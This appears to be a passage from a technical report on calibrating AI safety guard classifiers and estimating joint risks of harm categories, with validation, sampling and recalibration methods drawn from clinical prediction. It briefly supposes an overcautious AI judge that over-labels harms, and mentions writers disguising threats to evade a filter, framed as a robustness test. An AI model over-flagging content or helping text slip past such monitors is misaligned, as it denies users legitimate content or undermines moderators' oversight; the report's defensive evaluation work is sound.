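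The average calibration error for prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% for prompts and 24.0% for replies. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. High accuracy didn't prevent overconfidence. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

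In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced AI replies with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 16% after unsafe prompts, compared with 63% after safe ones. A guard with this fault can rate a harmless reply as risky because the prompt before it was unsafe.

Liu and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, which pulls overconfident probabilities towards 0.5. Contextual calibration measures the guard's bias on an empty input and corrects for it, and batch calibration estimates the same bias from a set of unlabelled texts. The table shows the average calibration error on four sets of replies for five of the nine guards.

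| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Temperature scaling usually helped a little. Contextual calibration did better on prompts but made most guards worse on replies. The gains from temperature scaling may have been small partly because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others.

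#### Results from 2026

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted the temperature on one half of a pool of texts and tested it on the other. This reduced the calibration error of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a much larger gain than in the 2024 study. The two studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an operator should fit the correction on texts from the system where the guard will run. Four dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general models, though several missed more harmful content outside the categories they were built for.

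Hu's results also show that an average calibration error can hide a bias in one direction. The general model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, and its calibration error was 73% on harmless texts but 3% on harmful ones.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of model, LLaDA-Guard. It hides the words of the prompt or reply and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first given the label "safe" and then given the label "unsafe". Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a recent guard that writes its verdict. Its average F1 was also slightly higher, at 84.9 against 82.8, although Qwen3Guard ranked texts better.

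LLaDA-Guard's conversion from score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of traffic is unsafe and the likelihoods are right, a text with a converted probability of 0.50 has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe. An operator would have to correct for the actual share of unsafe traffic before using the converted probability as the risk of any harm.

*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to predict a probability of harm as a reply begins, instead of a yes-or-no label. Like the other studies here, it evaluates a single overall risk. Liu and colleagues left out the category codes because guards and datasets define their categories differently. This work therefore does not test the calibration of the codes, which determines the split between 0.06, 0.14 and 0.20 in the example.

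Risk is also harder to estimate when a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the verdict's probability depends on the reasoning it wrote. The risk is therefore an average over all the reasoning it could have written. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that resampling the reasoning of one such guard changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Sampling it a few times would thus give almost every text a risk near 0 or 1, including many that human reviewers would disagree about.

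### How language models choose several labels

The closest evidence on the codes themselves comes from labelling emotions and moral values in text. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) showed ten examples to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then had them list all the labels that apply to a text. Each time a model wrote a label, the researchers recorded the probabilities of all the labels.

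The models usually put nearly all the probability on one label at each step, especially the larger and fine-tuned models. On a set of tweets labeled using 11 emotions, the second most probable label at the first step failed to be the next label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The next label written often had a probability near 0 one step earlier.

The list can still be a good chain despite this. If a guard always writes S1 before S9, then S9 can have a first-step probability of 0 and still follow S1 70% of the time. The extreme probabilities are a more serious problem. If every step has a probability near 1, the product is also near 1, and a text that divides human annotators gets a joint risk near 0 or 1.

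Ma and colleagues also found that the label probabilities differed little between when the model was about to stop and when it was about to continue. But they normalized over the labels alone, so this result doesn't measure how likely the model was to write a comma rather than end the list. In the S1 and S9 example, the difference between a joint risk of 0.14 and 0 depends on that choice.

The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of prompt examples with several labels. An operator who adapts a guard by putting examples in its prompt can therefore raise or lower every joint risk through the choice of examples. The result is also consistent with the concern about training on one category per text.

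#### Attempts to get better probabilities

Ma and colleagues tested several ways of estimating each label's probability by comparing the estimates with the share of annotators who chose that label. The table gives the total absolute error across all labels, so lower is better. The emotion dataset has seven labels and the moral dataset has six.

| Method | Emotions | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the 70B model wrote, counted as certain | 1.31 | 1.07 |
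| A separate question for each label | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Highest probability a label reached at any step | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned 70B model, labels it wrote | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Linear classifier on the 70B model's internal vector | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small encoder | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The small encoder, BERT, did best on both datasets. Its average error per emotion was 0.09, about half that of the large model's written labels. Training on the task gave BERT an advantage, but it also beat the fine-tuned 70B model.

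Taking the highest probability at any step improves on the written labels, but it doesn't follow the product rule. If the guard in the example writes "unsafe" and then "S1,S9", the highest probability for S9 is 0.70, while its actual probability given an unsafe verdict is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.85. None of these methods estimates a joint risk, and the comparison covers only separate labels.

### Generation compared with a small chain

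Writing even a short answer takes time. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guards on the same graphics processor, with inputs of different lengths.

| Guard model | Parameters | Output | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Structured text | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | One word | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Scores from one pass | 26 ms | 73 ms |

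ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard, but Zaratiana and colleagues found it faster, which they attribute to its single-word answer. An operator with a generative guard can therefore save the most time by stopping after the first token, which is enough to estimate the any-harm risk. Reasoning before answering takes even longer. Na's single-pass guard was about 150 times faster than a guard that reasons first, and had a slightly higher average F1 on replies.

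Computing a joint risk takes longer than writing one answer, because the operator has to score every list that contains both harms. With two categories in the prompt, the operator scores only a few short continuations, and the model can reuse its computation on the text. With all 14 categories in a fixed order, there are 16,383 lists, each of which adds at least one token. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, or about 260 trillion for all the lists. A linear chain on stored text vectors needs fewer than 200,000 additions for the same number of combinations.

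A clear advantage of the generative guard is that its categories are part of the prompt, so an operator can change a policy without collecting labels and fitting new links. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, Qwen3Guard also had a slightly higher average F1 on replies than GLiGuard (84.1 against 82.7). If a policy changes every week, the only practical option may be to score a two-category prompt on the few texts that the Fréchet bounds leave undecided.

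If the categories are fixed, an operator who already runs a generative guard can train a small chain on the guard's internal vector instead of having it generate the categories as text. This takes one pass through the model. The linear classifiers in the study by Ma and colleagues worked this way and came close to BERT, but they predicted each label separately, so a chain would also need the earlier labels as inputs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces 4,096 numbers per token, more than a small encoder does. A two-link chain would therefore have 8,195 parameters instead of 1,539, and would need more examples of the rarer harm to fit them.

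## Checking combined risks on safety data

An operator who wants to replace multiplication with a chain has to test both on the system's own replies, because published studies offer little guidance. A sensible order is to compare how well the two methods fit whole label sets, then check that the probabilities are calibrated for the combinations that trigger an action, and finally count the actions that would change. These tests come from information theory and clinical prediction, so applying them to harm categories is an extrapolation.

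### Comparing the log loss of whole label sets

Joint log loss is the average of −log P(y | x) over held-out texts, where x is a text and y is its complete set of true labels. It is low when a model gives high probability to the label sets that occur. The table shows the loss for the running example, in which hate and violence each have a risk of 0.20 and occur together with probability 0.12.

| True labels | Share of texts | Loss, multiplication | Loss, chain |
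|---|---|---|---|
| Both harms | 0.12 | 3.22 | 2.12 |
| Hate only | 0.08 | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| Violence only | 0.08 | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 1.001 | 0.895 |

The chain does worse on texts with exactly one harm, but its average loss is lower by 0.106 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the per-category risks and the chain are both correct, the expected gain equals the conditional mutual information of the labels:

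I(y₁; y₂ | x) = E[log P(y₁, y₂ | x) − log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x)].

This is 0 when the harms are conditionally independent and positive otherwise, whether they tend to occur together or apart. It also measures how much knowing one label helps predict the other, which is why adding the true hate label to a violence model gave the same 0.106 in the earlier dependence test.

With more than two labels, the gain is called the conditional total correlation. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns language models that write several words at once, describes it as the average amount of dependence a model leaves out by treating the parts as independent. *Accelerating Diffusion LLM Inference via Local Determinism Propagation* (2025) derives it as the information the first label gives about the second, plus the information the first two give about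 the third, and so on. In the three-category example, harassment adds 0.157 to the 0.106 for hate and violence, for a total of 0.263.

The chain's measured gain over multiplying scores can also come from better category scores. If the classifier gave each harm a score of 0.10 when the true risk was 0.20, the chain would appear to gain 0.195, of which 0.089 would be due to miscalibration. The operator should therefore recalibrate the scores before multiplying them. The operator can also multiply the chain's own per-category risks as a second baseline, which differs from the chain only in ignoring the dependence between harms.

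Most traffic is harmless, which lowers the average gain. On 1,000 replies like those in the example, the 95% interval around the gain of 0.106 would run from about 0.08 to 0.13. But if only 1% of replies are like those and the rest have almost no risk, the average gain is 0.001, and the operator would need about 8,000 random replies before the interval typically excluded zero. About 80 of the uncertain replies would give the same evidence. The operator can reasonably report the gain on uncertain replies separately, as long as it selects them by their scores. Selecting them by their labels would distort the comparison.

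A single text can make the average log loss infinite. If the chain gives probability 0 to "hate/threatening" without "hate", and an annotator has mistakenly labeled a text that way, the loss on that text is −log 0. The operator should correct such labels, or give every label set a small minimum probability and report that minimum.

The share of examples with every label correct, such as the 71.3% that Ji and colleagues report for a moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, cannot replace log loss.

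### Checking the calibration of each combination

A lower log loss shows that the chain is better on average. It doesn't show that a joint risk of 0.12 means 12 texts in 100. Martin and colleagues check this by treating the four outcomes for a pair as classes and fitting a multinomial regression to held-out cases. For hate and violence, one of its three equations is

log(P(both) / P(neither)) = α + β × log(P̂(both) / P̂(neither)),

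where P̂ is the model's predicted probability. The other equations have "hate only" and "violence only" in place of "both". To estimate the intercepts, Martin and colleagues fix every β at 1. To estimate the slopes, they let α and β vary together. In both cases each equation uses only the prediction for its own outcome.

For multiplied scores on 1,000 texts like those in the example, the intercepts would be as follows.

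| Outcome | Predicted texts | Observed texts | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harms | 40 | 120 | +0.98 |
| Hate only | 160 | 80 | −0.81 |
| Violence only | 160 | 80 | −0.81 |
| Neither | 640 | 720 | reference |

A positive intercept means the model underestimates an outcome relative to "neither". The exponential of 0.98 is 2.7, so the odds of both harms rather than neither are 2.7 times the predicted odds. The number of texts with both harms is three times the prediction. This ratio is slightly larger because multiplication also underestimates "neither".

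Estimating the slope requires texts with different risks. In the earlier normal copula example, when the risks of hate and violence drop from 0.20 each to 0.02 each, the predicted log-ratio for both harms falls by 5.0, from −2.8 to −7.8, while the true one falls by only 3.1. The slope is therefore about 0.6 (3.1/5.0), so the predictions are too extreme. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) explain in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* that a slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate.

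Intercepts of 0 and slopes of 1 show only weak calibration, because errors at different risk levels can still cancel out. Gehringer, Martin and colleagues (2023), who use this term in *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models*, therefore also recommend plotting observed proportions against predicted risks. The part of the plot near the threshold matters most. If an operator escalates texts at a joint risk of 0.10, about a tenth of the texts with predictions between 0.08 and 0.12 should contain both harms. Points on a multinomial plot scatter even when the plotting is correct, because texts with the same predicted risk of both harms can differ in their risks of the other outcomes.

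The multinomial slopes also depend on which outcome serves as the reference. Gehringer and colleagues mention a simpler version that avoids this by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event. In the example, this version gives an intercept of 1.19 for "both harms" and −0.37 for "at least one harm". The second is negative because multiplication overestimates that risk. For multiplied scores, the "both harms" regression is the same one that Park and Read use to test for dependence. The yes-or-no version is usually enough for an operator with a single escalation rule. The multinomial version is worth the effort when hate alone, violence alone and the two together lead to different actions.

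Checking every combination of harms is infeasible. A full multinomial recalibration, in which each equation uses the predictions for all the outcomes, has k(k − 1) parameters for k outcomes. A pair of harms has four outcomes and needs 12 parameters, while 14 categories have 16,384 possible label sets and need about 268 million.

Good calibration of the separate scores doesn't show that the combined risks are accurate either. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* (Dudbridge, 2020) distinguishes between two properties a model can have: each outcome's risk is right given that outcome's own score, and the risks are right given all the scores together. The second property implies the first, but not vice versa.

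### Counting the decisions that change

The operator can then run both methods at the real thresholds and look only at the texts on which they disagree. In the earlier example, a specialist review costs 3 and prevents a loss of 30 if the reply contains both harms, so a review is worthwhile when the joint risk is above 0.10. For the 1,000 texts in the running example, the chain sends every text to review, while multiplication sends none. The reviews cost 3,000 and prevent losses of 120 × 30 = 3,600, so the chain saves 600.

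The two methods can also be compared without adding up losses. When the chain escalates texts that multiplication doesn't, escalating them is the right choice if more than 10% contain both harms. If 120 out of 1,000 do, the 95% interval is about 10% to 14%, so even 1,000 disagreements are barely enough to show that the chain is better. The reduction in loss is also small, because a joint risk of 0.12 is close to the 10% threshold.

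Dudbridge's relative utility puts such a saving on a common scale by dividing it by what a perfect predictor would save. A perfect predictor would review only the 120 texts with both harms and save 120 × 27 = 3,240, so the chain's relative utility is 600/3,240, or 0.19. Multiplication has a relative utility of 0 because it sends no texts to review. Dudbridge also offers a shortcut for predictions that compare each outcome's risk with a separate threshold. It sets the joint risk at the thresholds to the product of the thresholds. This requires independent outcomes, so using it here would assume the multiplication rule that is being tested.

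The same comparison should include a direct classifier, which is the simpler choice if it makes the same decisions as the chain. If the chain changes only five decisions in 100,000, a better log loss is a weak reason to deploy it.

### How many labelled texts it takes

All these checks require many labeled texts when the combination is rare. If a random sample contains n texts with the combination, the 95% margin of error on its estimated frequency is about 1.96/√n of that frequency. A 20% margin therefore takes about 96 such texts. If the combination occurs in 0.1% of texts, the operator has to label about 96,000 random texts to find them, which takes 1,600 hours at one minute per text. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

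This gives only the overall frequency. Van Calster and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest outcome category for validating a yes-or-no risk model, which here would require 100,000 to 200,000 random texts. Gehringer and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet extended the formal sample-size criteria for validation to multinomial models. In their work on rheumatoid arthritis, they applied the yes-or-no criteria to each outcome paired with the reference and used the larger of the resulting sample sizes.

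#### Targeted sampling

Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring texts reduces the total labelling needed. Suppose a million replies include 1,000 with both hate and violence, and 900 of those are among the 20,000 with the highest product of hate and violence scores. The operator labels 2,000 replies from this group and 2,000 from the other 980,000.

The high-scoring sample would contain about 90 examples of violent hate, compared with 2 in a random sample of the same size. Ninety is enough to estimate its frequency in the high-scoring group to within about 20%. The sample of 2,000 from the other 980,000 would probably contain none, but that result would be consistent with as many as 1,470 among the 980,000. So 4,000 labels are enough to check whether joint risks are accurate near a high threshold, but not to estimate how much violent hate the classifier misses.

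Any average over traffic has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each high-scoring text represents 10 replies and each of the others represents 490, so they get those weights in the log loss, the intercepts and the counts of changed decisions. Dudbridge recommends the same correction, weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability, when the cases in a study are not a random sample. A single positive with a weight of 490 can dominate the result, so the operator should also report the two groups separately.

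Fitting the chain is less sensitive to how the sample was chosen. If texts are selected only by their scores, the probability of each label given the text stays the same, so a chain of the right form doesn't need weights. But selecting texts by label can bias the fit. For example, keeping every reply that users reported as violent hate would make violence and hate together look too common at every score.

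#### Fitting with few examples

Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, give three criteria for fitting a multinomial model. Overfitting should be at most about 10% for every pair of outcomes, the apparent share of explained variation should be within 0.05 of the share after correction for overfitting, and the overall frequency of each outcome should be known to within 0.05. In their example, a model that distinguishes five types of ovarian tumour using 17 parameters per equation needs 13,063 patients. The overfitting criterion requires this many because of one pair of rare types, which make up 5.0% and 3.4% of cases. The other two criteria require only 1,477 and 524 patients.

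Suppose two harms occur together in 0.1% of texts and separately in 0.9% each. If the only inputs are the two category scores, and the model explains 15% of the variation (the value they suggest when nothing better is known), their formula gives a required sample of about 24,000 texts. With a text vector of 768 numbers as input, it gives about 9 million. The third criterion does not help here, because its margin of 0.05 is fifty times the frequency of the combination. Even the 24,000 texts would include only about 24 with both harms, so the 20% margin is the stricter requirement.

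When such numbers can't be reached, Pate and colleagues suggest merging outcomes, using fewer inputs or openly accepting more overfitting for the pair that causes the problem. Merging makes sense only if the merged risk is useful. An operator who sends violent hate and violent harassment to the same team could merge them into "violent abuse", but not if one leads to a ban and the other to a warning.

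Regularization, a penalty that shrinks a model's weights, also limits overfitting. In a chain, shrinking the weight that the hate label has in the violence link moves the result back towards multiplying the scores. Since there is only one such weight per pair of labels, the operator can penalize the hundreds of text weights heavily and the label weights lightly or not at all. Gehringer and colleagues caution that the strength of the penalty also has to be estimated from the data, so regularization can't fully replace an adequate sample.

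### Faults in safety data

The clinical methods assume trustworthy outcomes and a sample that resembles the patients the model will serve. Safety datasets often have neither.

#### Test sets full of harmful text

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected answers from seven open-weight language models to about 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A model that estimates the joint risk of several harms in answers therefore needs labels on the answers themselves, preferably answers from the model that the operator runs.

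Leaving out harmless texts also changes the dependence between harms. Suppose the 1,000 texts in the running example come from a test set that kept only one harmless text in ten. Live traffic would then have 7,200 harmless texts with the same features instead of 720, for a total of 7,480 texts. If the harms were independent, the 200 hateful and 200 violent texts would overlap in about 5 cases, but they overlap in 120. Even with recalibrated scores, multiplication would underestimate the joint risk in live traffic by a factor of 22, compared with a factor of 3 in the test set.

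This fault is easy to recognise from the multinomial intercepts. If a chain were fitted on the test set and checked on live traffic, the intercepts for "both harms", "hate only" and "violence only" would all be −2.3, because each outcome is ten times rarer there relative to "neither". If a model fails to capture the dependence between the harms, the intercepts have opposite signs, as in the table for multiplied scores.

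#### Labels from one AI model

Mishra and colleagues used one language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label every answer as harmful or safe. On a sample of 1,050 answers, the model agreed with one human annotator on 95.4% and with the other on 92.6%, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.6%. This is good agreement for a single label, but one annotator marked 161 answers as harmful and the other marked 103. The dataset has no harm categories, so it can't be used to check whether the model's errors create correlations between categories.

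Such a link could easily arise. Suppose hate and violence are independent, each with a probability of 0.20, but an overcautious AI judge marks both harms on a tenth of the texts regardless of their content. Out of 1,000 texts, it would label 280 hateful, 280 violent and 136 both, whereas only about 78 would have both labels if the labels were independent. A chain would learn this excess and pass every check against the same judge's labels. As with strict human annotators, the operator can check whether the judge caused the excess by taking the hate label from one judge and the violence label from an unrelated judge or a person.

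The measured rates of rare combinations are also sensitive to small error rates. If a combination occurs in 0.1% of texts and the judge wrongly finds it in another 0.1%, half of the judge's positives are false. People should check every positive for the combinations that trigger an action, along with a sample of high-scoring negatives.

#### Annotators who mark only the main harm

Suppose annotators choose one harm for each of the 280 harmful texts in the running example, labelling 140 hateful, 140 violent and none as both. A chain fitted to these labels estimates the joint risk as 0, but the true value is 0.12. Its log loss on held-out labels is still 0.023 lower than multiplication's, because it has correctly learned that annotators never mark two harms. The chain would do better on every statistical check, although multiplication's estimate of 0.02 is closer to the truth.

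If the category totals add up exactly to the number of harmful texts, as they do in the first Llama Guard's dataset, nobody marked a second harm. The operator can check whether the labels missed any by having annotators answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category on a few hundred texts that scored fairly high in two categories. If many of these texts have two harms, the old labels are unsuitable for a classifier chain.

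#### Dependence that shifts

A joint risk can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose hate and violence each have a risk of 0.20 in both political threads and film reviews, but occur together in 18% of the threads and 6% of the reviews. If the two groups are equally common and the chain can't tell them apart, it predicts 0.12 for both. The overall calibration intercept is 0, but an operator with a threshold of 0.10 would escalate all the reviews even though their actual joint risk is 0.06. The operator could find the error by estimating a separate intercept for each language, topic and source, if each group has enough positives.

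People who try to evade the filter can deliberately change the dependence between harm categories. If violent hate triggers a review and hate alone doesn't, a writer has a reason to disguise the threat and leave the insult as it is. Random samples contain few such texts, so it is easier to take known examples of violent hate, rewrite the threats in code or in another language, and compare the estimated joint risks before and after. The labels haven't changed, so a large drop is an error. The operator should also test the chain on a later month of traffic and on a type of attack that was absent from its training data.

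Van Calster and colleagues show how far calibration can drift even without an adversary. They tested a model, originally based on data from 197 women, that predicts how a pregnancy will develop when ultrasound can't locate it. Among 1,422 later patients at the same hospital, the model still distinguished the three outcomes very well, but its calibration intercepts were 1.19 and 0.60 and its calibration slopes were 0.82 and 0.71. Among 873 patients at another hospital, the slopes were 0.63 and 0.44. An operator who monitors only ranking measures would miss a similar drift in joint risks.

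### When to recalibrate and when to refit

The pattern of errors usually indicates how much of the chain needs to change.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar intercepts for all harmful outcomes, but not 0 | A different share of harmless texts | New intercepts |
| Slopes below 1 in every group | Overfitting | New intercepts and slopes |
| Correct category risks, wrong joint risk | Changed dependence | New label weights |
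| Correct on average, wrong by language or topic | Dependence that varies between texts | Refit with terms for the groups |
| New encoder or new category definitions | Inputs or labels with a new meaning | Refit the whole chain |

When the share of harmless texts changes, the operator can correct the chain's joint distribution directly. In the test-set example, the operator would divide the probability of every harmful label set by ten, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Adjusting each category's score separately would not give the same result.

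In the pregnancy study, recalibration with new intercepts and slopes produced most of the improvement seen with a complete refit. At the original hospital, recalibration lowered the Brier score, an error measure that is lower for better predictions, from 0.172 to 0.158, and a complete refit lowered it to 0.157. At the other hospital, the score fell from 0.286 to 0.267 with recalibration and to 0.266 with a complete refit.

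To choose between the options, Van Calster and colleagues propose a sequence of likelihood ratio tests. The analyst compares the refitted model first with the original, then with a version that has new intercepts only, and then with one that has new intercepts and slopes. The analyst keeps the first of these simpler versions that the refit doesn't significantly improve on. In both hospitals the tests favored the refit even though its advantage was tiny, because large samples make small improvements significant. An operator should therefore also check whether refitting changes any decisions.

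For very small models, though, refitting is simpler than full recalibration. A multinomial model that uses only the hate and violence scores has nine parameters, while full recalibration of its four outcomes has twelve. With any of these updates, the texts used to adjust the model can't also serve as the final test, and neither can near-copies of them. Mishra and colleagues, for example, kept all the answers to a given prompt together in either the training data or the test data.

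### A reporting checklist

A report on a joint model for harm categories should give readers enough to judge whether it improves on multiplication. It should include:

1. The event, such as "hate and violence in the same reply", with the category definitions, the action it triggers and the threshold.
2. The data: which model wrote the replies, how the operator sampled and weighted them, who labelled them, whether annotators judged every category separately, and how many texts contain the combination.
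3. The dependence test, with observed and expected co-occurrence at similar scores, overall and by language and source.
4. The joint log loss of the chain, of multiplied scores after recalibration and of any other joint model. A direct classifier has no joint log loss, so its log loss on the event itself should appear beside theirs.
5. The intercept and slope for each combination that triggers an action, with confidence intervals and a plot of the region around the threshold.
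6. The number of decisions that change in each direction, the share of those changes that were correct, and the resulting gain or loss.
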